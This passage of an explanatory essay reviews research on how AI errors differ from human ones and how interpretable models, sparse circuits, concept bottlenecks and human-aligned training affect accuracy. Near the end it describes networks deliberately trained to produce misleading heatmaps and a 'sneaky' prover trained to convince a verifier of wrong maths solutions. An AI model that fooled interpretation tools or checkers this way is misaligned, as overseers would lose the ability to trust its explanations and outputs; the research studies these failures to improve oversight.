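In another experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or an AI. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. When the AI had a name and a chatty manner, 34% of participants ended up using it for both kinds, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a similar habit with a later model, GPT-4o. People's predictions of its choices were closer to human choices than to its actual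 choices.

### How far machine errors resemble human ones

Treating a model like a person would work well enough if it made the same mistakes as people. Researchers often measure this overlap with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same picture with how often that would happen by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Suppose a person and a network are each right on 80% of pictures. By chance, both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 77.6%, the error consistency is (0.776 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.3.

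*LAION-C* (2025) found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and image models. Difficulty can skew such comparisons, so *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) grouped distorted photographs by how hard they were for people. People's errors matched other people's more closely than any model's did. Among the models, those trained on both pictures and text came closest overall. Vision transformers, a widely used type of network, were often very accurate but had the least human-like errors on mildly distorted pictures, so a good score doesn't show that a model fails in familiar ways.

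On mildly distorted pictures, though, when both a person and a model were wrong, several of the models chose the same wrong label as the person almost as often as another person did. But these figures are averages over many errors, so a model could score well and still call one cube in a million a hippopotamus.

Language models can resemble people more closely, partly because people's reasoning is less orderly than one might expect. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both people and models often got this wrong, although they did well when the soup was on the stove. People were also worse at working out directions relative to a painting than relative to a city, though this difference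 shouldn't matter. People averaged 71% correct. A second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw some of their missed questions again.

So people's errors can be subtle too, because irrelevant details can trigger them. They are hardly radical, though, since it is easy to see why mentioning a stove might make someone think of hot soup. The model that matched people best got only 61% right, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90% and 87% but matched people less well. If this holds generally, people's mistakes will become a worse guide to a model's mistakes as models improve. But part of the mismatch may exist only because the better models avoided mistakes that people made.

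Human judgement can sometimes help predict where a model will fail. *SciPredict* (2026) asked people and language models to predict the results of scientific experiments. Models did better on the questions that people rated easier and more feasible to predict, but the models' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. Whether models tend to fail on the questions people find hard seems to depend on the task, so a reviewer would have to test this for the task at hand.

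### How people react to odd mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether people react to errors the way Humphreys thinks they should react to Roger, using Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install one is useless but understandable, while an answer about the best baby food is useless and bizarre. They showed parents and expectant parents real errors of both kinds, which other parents had rated equally useless. After the more reasonable errors, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% after the less reasonable ones.

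Dreyfuss and Raux consider this a mistake, because most of Dewey's answers were very useful and an odd error is weaker evidence about a chatbot's ability than about a person's. Humphreys would presumably side with the parents. But a parent who gets an answer about baby food notices the error at once and loses a few seconds. Roger's hippopotamus is just as harmless to someone looking at the same photograph. Radical errors are dangerous mainly when nobody checks the answer against the input, or when the person checking doesn't know enough to see that it is absurd.

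A later experiment didn't find the same clear reaction. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. They bid 27 cents on average after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the failures were on simple diagrams and 25 when they were on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

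Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unfamiliar pattern of errors as long as it is clear, and a tool that fails on the simplest diagrams is easy to figure out. That fits with Dewey, whose odd answers followed no pattern that parents could learn. If so, strange errors hinder sensible reliance more by being subtle than by being radical. The experiment didn't vary how easy the pattern was to learn, so this remains a guess.

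### Blame and compensation

Rathkopf and Heinrichs also ask who is to blame when a strange error harms someone. People are normally culpable only if they knew what their actions would probably lead to, or if they skipped a step that would have told them. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that there is no such step for strange errors, because nobody has a theory that predicts what they will be like. This is a little too strong, since researchers find some strange errors by searching, as ImageNet-A shows, though no search finds them all.

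Rathkopf and Heinrichs still think people can sometimes be to blame. Developers are culpable for ordinary errors that careful testing would have revealed. They are also culpable if they know that strange errors happen and ignore this when deciding how people will use the system. Patients may need to hear about the risk before they consent to treatment that relies on AI, and anyone who hides it from them shares the blame for harm they couldn't have foreseen. It can still be hard to say who did what, because one company often builds a general model and another group adapts it for medicine. Rathkopf and Heinrichs therefore recommend exploring ways to compensate victims without first finding a culprit, while still trying to hold bad actors liable.

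In their brain tumour example, the hospital couldn't have known that a particular pattern in a scan would lead to a diagnosis of meningitis. But it could have known that the system would sometimes name the wrong disease, and it is to blame if it didn't ask a neurologist to look at the scan before treatment began. If the neurologist missed the tumour too, perhaps nobody is to blame, but the patient has suffered the same harm and would have the same claim to compensation.

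## Whether accuracy has to cost intelligibility

A hospital worried about strange errors might look for a system whose features its doctors can understand. People often object that such a system would be less accurate. This objection can mean three different things:

- The most accurate possible model for a task is one that people can't understand.
- Among the models that people actually build, the more accurate ones tend to be harder to understand.
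- Changing a model to make it easier to understand makes it less accurate.

Any of these could be true without the others. Suppose simplifying a network always makes it slightly less accurate, but large networks start out both more accurate and easier to understand than small ones. The accurate models would then be the intelligible ones, even though simplifying any of them would make it less accurate. Or suppose the teams that compete for accuracy never try to make their models intelligible. Accurate models would then tend to be hard to understand, even if an intelligible one could do just as well.

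### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin argues that the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy on a given dataset is close to the best, is often large and varied. If so, it probably contains models that simpler ones can closely approximate. Some of those simpler models are then probably accurate enough to be in the set too, and people may be able to understand them.

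The set is large mainly because of noise. Suppose that borrowers' risk of default falls smoothly from 8% to 3% as income rises, apart from a few bumps of half a percentage point. If the lender has 1,000 borrowers at each income level, chance alone typically moves the recorded default rate at each level by about 0.7 points. A smooth curve and a bumpy one therefore fit the records about equally well, and the smooth one is easier to read.

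D'Amour and colleagues saw it as a problem that different models can be equally accurate, but Rudin thinks this lets experts choose one that makes sense to them.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 pieces of information. A program called CORELS produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases.

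CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01 and there are 10,000 cases, a rule is kept only if it reduces the number of errors by at least 100. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that three rules can match the best machine-learning models. But Rudin also cites studies in which readable machine-learning models predicted reoffending about as well as standard ones. In a 2018 competition to predict credit default, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but a readable model did just as well.

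The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate models generally have to be complex. Rudin replies that Breiman was probably comparing complex models with ones that were too simple, such as formulas in which risk rises or falls in a straight line with age. The risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. An additive model, the kind that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, can represent that curve and still fit on a sheet of paper.

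Rudin's argument shows that insisting on a readable model may reduce accuracy very little. It doesn't show that the best model is readable, since a model only has to be close to the best to belong to the Rashomon set. A readable model can still make strange decisions, as the felt-pad formula does.

### Tables, pictures and text

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems, most of which involve tables of records. Two borrowers with identical records can have different outcomes, but a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin therefore counts image recognition and language as non-noisy, and accepts that they may offer fewer equally good models to choose from.

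Even for tables, the competition has become stronger. Rudin suggested judging whether a model is close to the best by comparing it with boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Tabular foundation models are newer neural networks that learn from many other tables before being given the one in question. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one such model, TabPFN, averaged 0.854 across 49 data sets, compared with 0.828 for a standard boosted-tree program. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that a later version beat another leading boosted-tree program on 13 of 14 sets of loan records. Results on medical records were more mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN and boosted trees each did better on four of eight tables, and the trees were clearly better on two sets of hospital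 records.

Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had not made progress on many noisy problems and could not do so. They now seem to have made a little progress on loan records. These figures compare one hard-to-read type of model with another, so they don't show how a readable model would do. But a readable model that only matches boosted trees may now be slightly less accurate than the best model.

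For pictures, Rudin relies on examples instead of the Rashomon argument. Chen, Li and colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. A viewer can see which parts the network matched, but the network learns its own measure of similarity, so two throats might match because of a texture too faint for people to see.

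Nobody has the most accurate possible model for recognising pictures or writing text, so nobody can test whether it would be intelligible. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem about fragile clues covers only invented data, and the theorem about language drift uses a measure that doesn't track readability, so neither settles whether greater accuracy requires less intelligibility.

### Testing nine vision models, then 835

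It is easier to test whether accurate models tend to be harder to understand, because the models already exist. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested nine image networks. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated one unit of a network and pictures that activated it least. They then guessed which of two new pictures would activate it strongly. Together, they gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 units.

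With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, although the networks' own accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. People did slightly worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. In a follow-up, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar pictures look. Across 835 models, the more accurate ones tended to get lower interpretability scores. However, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that among convolutional networks, an older type of image model, the smaller and less accurate ones were usually harder to interpret.

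Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the guessing task. A participant who has no idea what a unit responds to may still see that it doesn't respond to corn, and so reject the picture of corn. To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating examples with moderately activating ones that carried almost no information about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

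This matters because the advantage differs between networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had scored ResNet-50 at 83% and ViT-B/32 at 80%. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead. The program that scored 835 models performed the same task, and its designers checked it against the same human answers, so its results may have the same problem.

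### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which participants couldn't succeed by elimination. They also switched from testing single units to using sparse autoencoders, because one unit often contributes to several overlapping features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions in a layer and rewrites the layer's activity as a sum of just a few of them.

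Suppose a layer has three units, and the list includes (1, 1, 0), which stands for fur, and (0, 1, 1), which stands for wheels. If the units' values are (2, 3, 1), the autoencoder can rewrite them as twice the first direction plus once the second. The middle unit is confusing on its own because it responds to both fur and wheels. In the real study, most lists had 7,680 directions, of which at most 38 could be active at any one spot in a picture. The autoencoder doesn't supply names like "fur", so people have to work those out.

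The study compared six networks that share a general design called the vision transformer. Two had ordinary supervised training, in which a network learns to match labels. The other four were foundation models, large general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. For each of 559 pictures, the researchers picked the three features that mattered most to each network's answer. Participants learned about a feature from nine photographs that strongly activated it, heatmaps showing which parts of the photographs did so, and a computer-generated picture.

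In the pointing task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new picture. A click on a spot with exactly average activity scored 50, and a click on the most active spot scored 100. For example, if the average activity was higher than the activity in 70% of the picture, and the clicked spot was more active than 94% of it, the click covered 24 of the 30 percentage points between the average and the maximum and scored 50 + 50 × 24/30 = 90.

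In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A program measured how well each description fitted the relevant parts of the nine photographs, and another measured how similar different people's descriptions were. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks:

| Network | Training | Pointing (chance is 50) | Fit of description (chance is 0.19) | Agreement between people | Confidence |
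|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Pictures and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Pictures and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size, on pointing, fit and agreement. The scoring method is unlikely to explain the gap. CLIP itself scored how well the descriptions fitted, but ViT-B still beat all four foundation models when the researchers used six other programs to score them.

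The autoencoders are a more serious worry. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested one on a small language model whose true features they knew. The average similarity between a true feature and the closest one the autoencoder found was only 0.465, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the features that participants struggled with may have been artefacts of the autoencoder. Colin and colleagues partly checked for this by training a second autoencoder for each network. Between 50% and 84% of features had a match in the second autoencoder, and counting only those features changed no pointing score by more than 3.3 points.

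### Whether there was a trade-off

Colin and colleagues conclude that the gap isn't a consequence of greater capability, because they found no statistically significant correlation between intelligibility and performance. The correlations with accuracy on ImageNet were −0.48 for pointing, −0.60 for fit and −0.48 for agreement. For labelling every part of a scene, they were −0.54, −0.77 and −0.69. For telling which patches of a picture belong to the same object, all three were close to zero.

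But the results don't show that accuracy and intelligibility are independent, because with only six models even a large correlation may not be significant. On the researchers' test, it has to reach about 0.81 in either direction. A rough 95% interval around −0.60 runs from −0.95 to 0.41, or from a severe trade-off to a moderate benefit. If the true correlation were −0.6, the result would not be significant in more than three out of four studies of six models.

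The study's main finding fits the view that more accurate models are harder to understand, since the foundation models scored higher on ImageNet and lower on intelligibility than the supervised networks. But the two groups were also trained differently, and six models aren't enough to tell whether accuracy or training explains the difference in intelligibility.

Comparing DINOv2 and SigLIP with CLIP gives better evidence against a strict trade-off. Both matched CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but scored about eight points lower on pointing. Two models can therefore be equally accurate on ImageNet while people understand one much better than the other.

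### What predicted understanding

Two other properties went along with intelligibility much more closely. One was locality, which means that a feature is active in a small part of the picture. Colin and colleagues measured it with a score that is 1 if all the activity is in one pixel and 0 if it is spread evenly. For a picture of n pixels with activities x, the score is

(√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

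where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the activities and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If four pixels out of 100 are equally active and the rest are off, the score is (10 − 4/2)/9, or about 0.89. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with fit and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, because a feature confined to a bird's beak gives people something definite to look at, whereas one spread over half the scene leaves them guessing what its parts have in common.

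The other property was broad agreement with human categories, such as whether a network's features place a buffalo closer to a spider than to grass, as people do. This agreement correlated with all three measures at about 0.85 on one collection of human judgements, but on a second collection the correlations were 0.6 to 0.7 and not significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as how similar two species of butterfly look, didn't predict intelligibility.

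These results come from the same six models, so they have the same weakness as the correlations with accuracy. The researchers calculated about thirty correlations, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. Locality is the more convincing of the two, since it predicted all three measures. But networks with local features may differ in other ways, so researchers would have to change the locality of a single network to show that locality makes features easier to understand.

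People felt surest about DINOv2's features, but that network came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on fit. The participants who thought they understood how judges assess risk made a similar mistake. A reviewer's sense of understanding a feature is therefore weak evidence that they do, and asking them to predict where the feature will appear next is a better test.

### What a more readable network costs

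Restricting a model to a readable form can't improve its best possible fit to the training data, because every readable model was already available without the restriction. But a readable model can still predict better in practice. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where switching programs changed the results on a fixed set of records by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the records, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than switching programs did. A short model also reduces clerical mistakes, because people have less data to enter. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

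The clearest measurements of this trade-off in language models come from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on computer code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually keeping fewer. The sparsest networks kept about one weight in 1,000, so each unit had only a few connections for a person to trace.

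The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could do it while every other unit stayed fixed at its average value. The circuit for quotation marks needed only nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, the network copies the second unit's value from the position where the first unit detected the opening mark, and that value determines the closing mark.

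A second circuit decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute this average. The full network failed on long lists, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Understanding the circuit let the researchers predict this error before seeing it, which people can rarely do for strange errors.

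Circuits in the sparse networks were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse, so greater intelligibility came with lower accuracy. But when the researchers made the network larger and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, the circuits got smaller and the predictions improved.

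Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary networks of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes it as difficult to keep sparse networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Restricting how many units are active at once may be cheaper than restricting the weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina tried this in their small language model, which they trained on children's stories. They found that its prediction error was roughly

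1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015,

where M is the relative width of certain layers and K is the number of units in each of those layers that can be active at once. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the error by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. To measure intelligibility, another language model described what each unit responds to and then used the description to predict when the unit would be active. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse network and 61% for an ordinary one with the same prediction error, where guessing gives 50%. The sparse network's layers were eight times as wide. Korznikov and colleagues didn't repeat this test with people, though they looked at 20 units themselves and found all 20 understandable.

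### Small circuits that describe the wrong thing

These measurements are useful only if the circuits describe what the network really does. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar networks on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse ones have smaller circuits. Drori then used the search program to look for a circuit that performs an absurd task, answering "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The program found one with about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 units.

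In another test, the network had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The search for circuits used only sentences in which the two names had different genders. On those, a circuit can match the gender of the first name or pick the opposite of the second name's gender, and both rules give the right answer. When both names had the same gender, the full network still gave the right answer 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost never did. They were following the second rule, which the network can't have been using.

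Drori blames the search for circuits, not the sparse training. Drori's version also set the unused units to zero instead of their averages, which made the circuits smaller and may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit badly damages the full network's performance, but this doesn't show that the circuit does the same job inside the network as alone. Judging by the size of the smallest circuit may therefore overstate how much people have understood, and it is unclear how much of the sixteen-fold difference would remain with a stricter test.

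People can also try to understand a model better without changing it. One way is to use sparse autoencoders, and another is to use the network's own units. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these units can describe a language model's computations about as sparsely as an autoencoder's features can. A better description doesn't make the model less accurate, because the model still gives the same answers.

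## Training models to use patterns people recognise

To remove a network's strange features, developers have to change what it learns, because a better description leaves them in place. They can restrict its inputs, add named concepts partway through the network, train it on human judgements, train it to withstand small changes to its input or, with a language model, train the text it writes before its answer.

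### Choosing inputs that people understand

Explanations of how a model reached a decision from tables of records usually name the features that mattered most. If a bank says it refused a loan because the applicant's "character" was too low, that helps only people who know what "character" measures. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire about how understandable individual features are, which people can fill in before a model is trained. They refined the wording with experts, focus groups and a pilot study, then tested the questionnaire on 1,440 people.

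For a numerical feature, people rate eight statements from 1 to 5. Five are about the feature itself, including whether people know what it measures and can tell a high value from a low one. The other three are about its link to the outcome: whether a model should use it, whether it is important and whether its influence is fair. The feature's score is its average rating.

The usual way to choose five features is to keep the five that predict best. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, instead took the ten best predictors and kept the five that people understood best. They tried this on the records of phone customers, to predict who would switch company, and of patients, to predict who smoked. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, repeated the test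 with more raters and slightly shorter shortlists. The models were decision trees, which ask a series of simple questions, and random forests, which combine many such trees. The figures below average a model's accuracy on the two groups, such as smokers and non-smokers, so guessing gives 50%:

| Test | Five best predictors | Five chosen for understanding too |
|---|---|---|
| First study, customers, tree | 74.56% | 73.08% |
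| First study, customers, forest | 75.05% | 75.26% |
| First study, patients, tree | 76.05% | 75.57% |
| First study, patients, forest | 75.70% | 75.49% |
| Second study, customers, forest | 75.35% | 75.25% |
| Second study, patients, forest | 75.40% | 75.54% |

The largest loss is about 1.5 percentage points, and most of the differences could easily be chance. But every model in the table has only five features. In the second study, an untuned forest that used all 24 features of the patients' records averaged 83.1%. For patients, keeping the explanation to five features therefore lowered the average by seven or eight points, while preferring understandable features barely lowered it. For customers, the untuned forest with every feature averaged only 73.3%, so the limit of five seems to have caused no loss there.

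Readers mildly preferred explanations with the understandable features when they compared explanations in pairs. Sixty people chose them in 185 of 300 comparisons about customers and 200 of 300 about patients. When 59 other people rated the explanations one at a time, the ratings did not differ reliably. Both tests measured only what people thought they understood.

People can understand a feature without recognising it as a reason. In the second study's patient model, the selection replaced two blood measurements with age and weight, but the feature with the most influence was height, which hardly anybody would call a reason to think that someone smokes.

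### Felt pads on the scale

The felt-pad lender would have the same problem. Suppose it records how many packets each customer bought and asks a loan officer to rate that feature. The officer knows what a packet of felt pads is, so she gives a 5 to all five statements about the feature itself. She gives a 1 to the three statements about its link to default, and the average is (25 + 3)/8 = 3.5. Suppose she also finds the ratio of debt to income a little confusing but thinks it matters, so she gives it five 3s and three 4s. Its average is (15 + 12)/8, or about 3.4. A lender that ranked features by their average would keep the felt pads and drop the ratio.

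The lender could avoid this by setting a separate minimum for the statements about the outcome. The effect on predictive accuracy depends on the other columns. If felt pads are the only feature, dropping them moves every applicant back to the same predicted risk of 5.2%. If an income column carries most of the same information, the model loses little accuracy.

Changing a model can also make a reviewer happier without making the model any sounder. Suppose again that everyone who bought felt pads also bought a carbon-monoxide monitor, and that raters think buying a monitor shows a sensible concern for safety. The lender could replace the felt-pad column with the monitor column without changing any prediction about its past borrowers. The decisions would now really depend on monitors, and the officer might accept that as a reason, but nobody would have learned anything about why these people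 repay.

### Forcing a prediction through named concepts

A questionnaire won't help with pictures, because nobody can rate the meaning of a pixel. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead had a network's first part score a list of concepts that people had named in advance. The second part sees only those scores and has to predict the answer from them. Each training picture therefore needs labels for the concepts as well as the answer. In the version that trains both parts together, the network minimises

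(error on the answer) + λ × (error on the concepts),

and a larger λ puts more pressure on the scores to match their names.

Koh and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model to detect signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint in knee X-rays, then use those signs to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network. They also trained one to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. It got about 80% right when they trained its two parts together, compared with about 82% for an ordinary network. A user can also correct a mistake partway through. For example, a doctor who sees that there is no bone spur can change that score and get a new prediction.

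The list of concepts limits what such a model can detect. In the study of knee pain, the network may have picked up signs of damage that radiologists don't usually measure. A bottleneck restricted to their usual features would leave out any such signs, so a method that guarantees familiar reasons could also have prevented the discovery.

### How other information leaks through

The guarantee is also incomplete, because a concept score, usually a number between 0 and 1, can carry more information than its name suggests. This is called leakage.

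Suppose the lender builds a bottleneck with the concept "steady income", and two applicants with steady incomes differ only in that one bought felt pads. The network gives that applicant a score of 0.97 and the other 0.91. Both scores are close to 1, so the penalty for getting the concept wrong is small. If the second part of the model converts the scores to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), they become 3.48 and 2.31. A weight of −0.98 on that difference changes the default prediction by −1.14, which is the weight felt pads had in the original formula. The felt pads therefore still affect the prediction, but the explanation attributes their effect to "steady income".

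Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that real concept scores carry information beyond their concepts, and that the obvious remedies don't fully prevent this. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the lender's case. But ten rounded scores still have 1,024 possible combinations, and a network could use an unlikely one as a signal.

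Another remedy is to train the second part on the correct concept labels, so that training does not reward the first part for adding extra information. Koh and colleagues' separately trained version identified only about 76% of the birds. Some of the loss of four percentage points may come from removing leaked information, but the second part may also be less accurate on imperfect scores because it was trained only on perfect labels.

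### Looking where people look

People can also show a network which parts of an image they use without naming them. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used data from online games in which a player uncovers the parts of a photograph they think matter until a partner can recognise the object. The larger game covered almost 200,000 photographs. People mostly uncovered animals' faces and the useful parts of objects, such as the blade of a shovel.

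The researchers compared these choices with heatmaps from 84 networks, on a scale where 100% is the agreement between two groups of people. The network that matched people best scored 38%. The most accurate one, which labelled 85.8% of photographs correctly, scored 22%, about the same as a network that was right 63% of the time. Half of the 84 did no better than one average human map applied to every photograph, which mostly highlights the middle. All these networks are now old, but the researchers could use the comparison in training.

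One method adds a second penalty to the usual one for wrong labels. This penalty grows as the network's heatmap differs more from the human one, compared at several levels of detail. Four networks trained this way were more accurate and closer to people than the same designs with ordinary training.

Heatmaps show only which parts of an image a network relies on, so a network trained this way could still use a texture too faint for people to see, as long as the texture is on the dog's face. A penalty on heatmaps can also change the heatmaps while leaving the network's use of patterns mostly the same. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) deliberately trained networks to produce misleading heatmaps, and the networks lost little accuracy.

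A better test hides part of the picture and records the answer. Fel and colleagues briefly showed 199 people photographs with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible, and asked whether each contained an animal. Researchers can give networks the same test, and a misleading heatmap won't improve their scores. Among networks with ordinary training, the more accurate ones were again less like people.

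### Grouping things as people do

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) used a different kind of human judgement, in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Given two dogs of different breeds and a fish, nearly everyone picks the fish. Given a dog, a fish and a chair, most would pick the chair, because the other two are animals. Networks are much worse at broad distinctions like this. One common network placed lizards near plants and fruit, apparently because of texture, colour or background.

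Collecting enough human judgements to retrain a large network would be expensive, so the researchers first adjusted an existing network to match a smaller set. This "teacher" network matched people's choices 61.7% of the time, and the maximum possible was about 67% because people disagree with one another. The researchers then used the teacher to label large numbers of new picture triplets, and trained other networks to reproduce its labels and its confidence in each one.

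Before the training, the networks agreed with people on broad distinctions 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. After it, they agreed 66% to 69% of the time. That is more often than two people agree with each other (62%), because the test compares each network with the majority's choice, and one person often differs from the majority. The networks also became less certain about the triplets that people took longer to judge.

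The training also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases when the researchers tested networks on ten sets of pictures, with one labelled example per class. On the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, accuracy rose for every network, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

This training could make errors less radical, because a network that keeps animals together is more likely to mistake a lizard for a snake than for a fruit. The accuracy figures count only right answers, so they don't show whether that happened. Even after the training, a network could recognise the lizard by a pattern that nobody can see and then correctly place it among the animals. Colin and colleagues linked intelligible features to human-like broad categories, and even more closely to locality, but they compared finished networks and didn't retrain any.

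### Training against small changes

Robust training goes after the invisible patterns directly. For each training picture, an attacker program looks for the small change that hurts the network most, and the network then trains on the altered picture with its original label. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

E[max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)],

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer and δ is any permitted change. A feature that a tiny δ can reverse is useless under this rule, however well it predicts the label on ordinary pictures.

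On the invented data with 10,000 weak clues, robust training would lower accuracy by about five points. Real classifiers have lost more. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, while accuracy under a strong attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%.

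A robust network loses some accuracy, but its users may find it easier to understand. Tsipras and colleagues mapped which pixels affected the output most. For ordinary networks the map looked like noise, while for robust ones it followed edges and shapes that people could recognise. The researchers also made much larger changes to the pictures to force a different answer. When a robust network's answer changed, the altered picture had begun to look like the new class, so a person could see what had made the difference.

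But a feature can be robust and still be a bad reason. The source tag on the horse photographs is a line of visible text, and small colour changes won't erase it. Robust training would therefore let a classifier keep using the tag, and might even make it rely on the tag more, since it would have fewer other clues. Robust training also protects only against the kinds of changes the attacker was allowed to make, so a network that resists small changes in colour may still fail when somebody rotates the picture.

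### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

Training a language model only for right answers does not limit language drift, and even its final solutions can become harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to prevent this on school maths problems by training one model, the prover, to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, would accept. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

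The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier of a correct solution when it plays the "helpful" role, and of a wrong solution when it plays the "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrain the verifier on both kinds of solution and start another round. Because the verifier keeps learning to spot the sneaky prover's tricks, the helpful prover can't succeed just by sounding confident.

Over the rounds, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the small model, not people, had taken part in training. When the researchers trained a model for correctness alone, people made nearly twice as many mistakes about its most heavily optimised solutions as about its less optimised ones. However, the helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as that model's.

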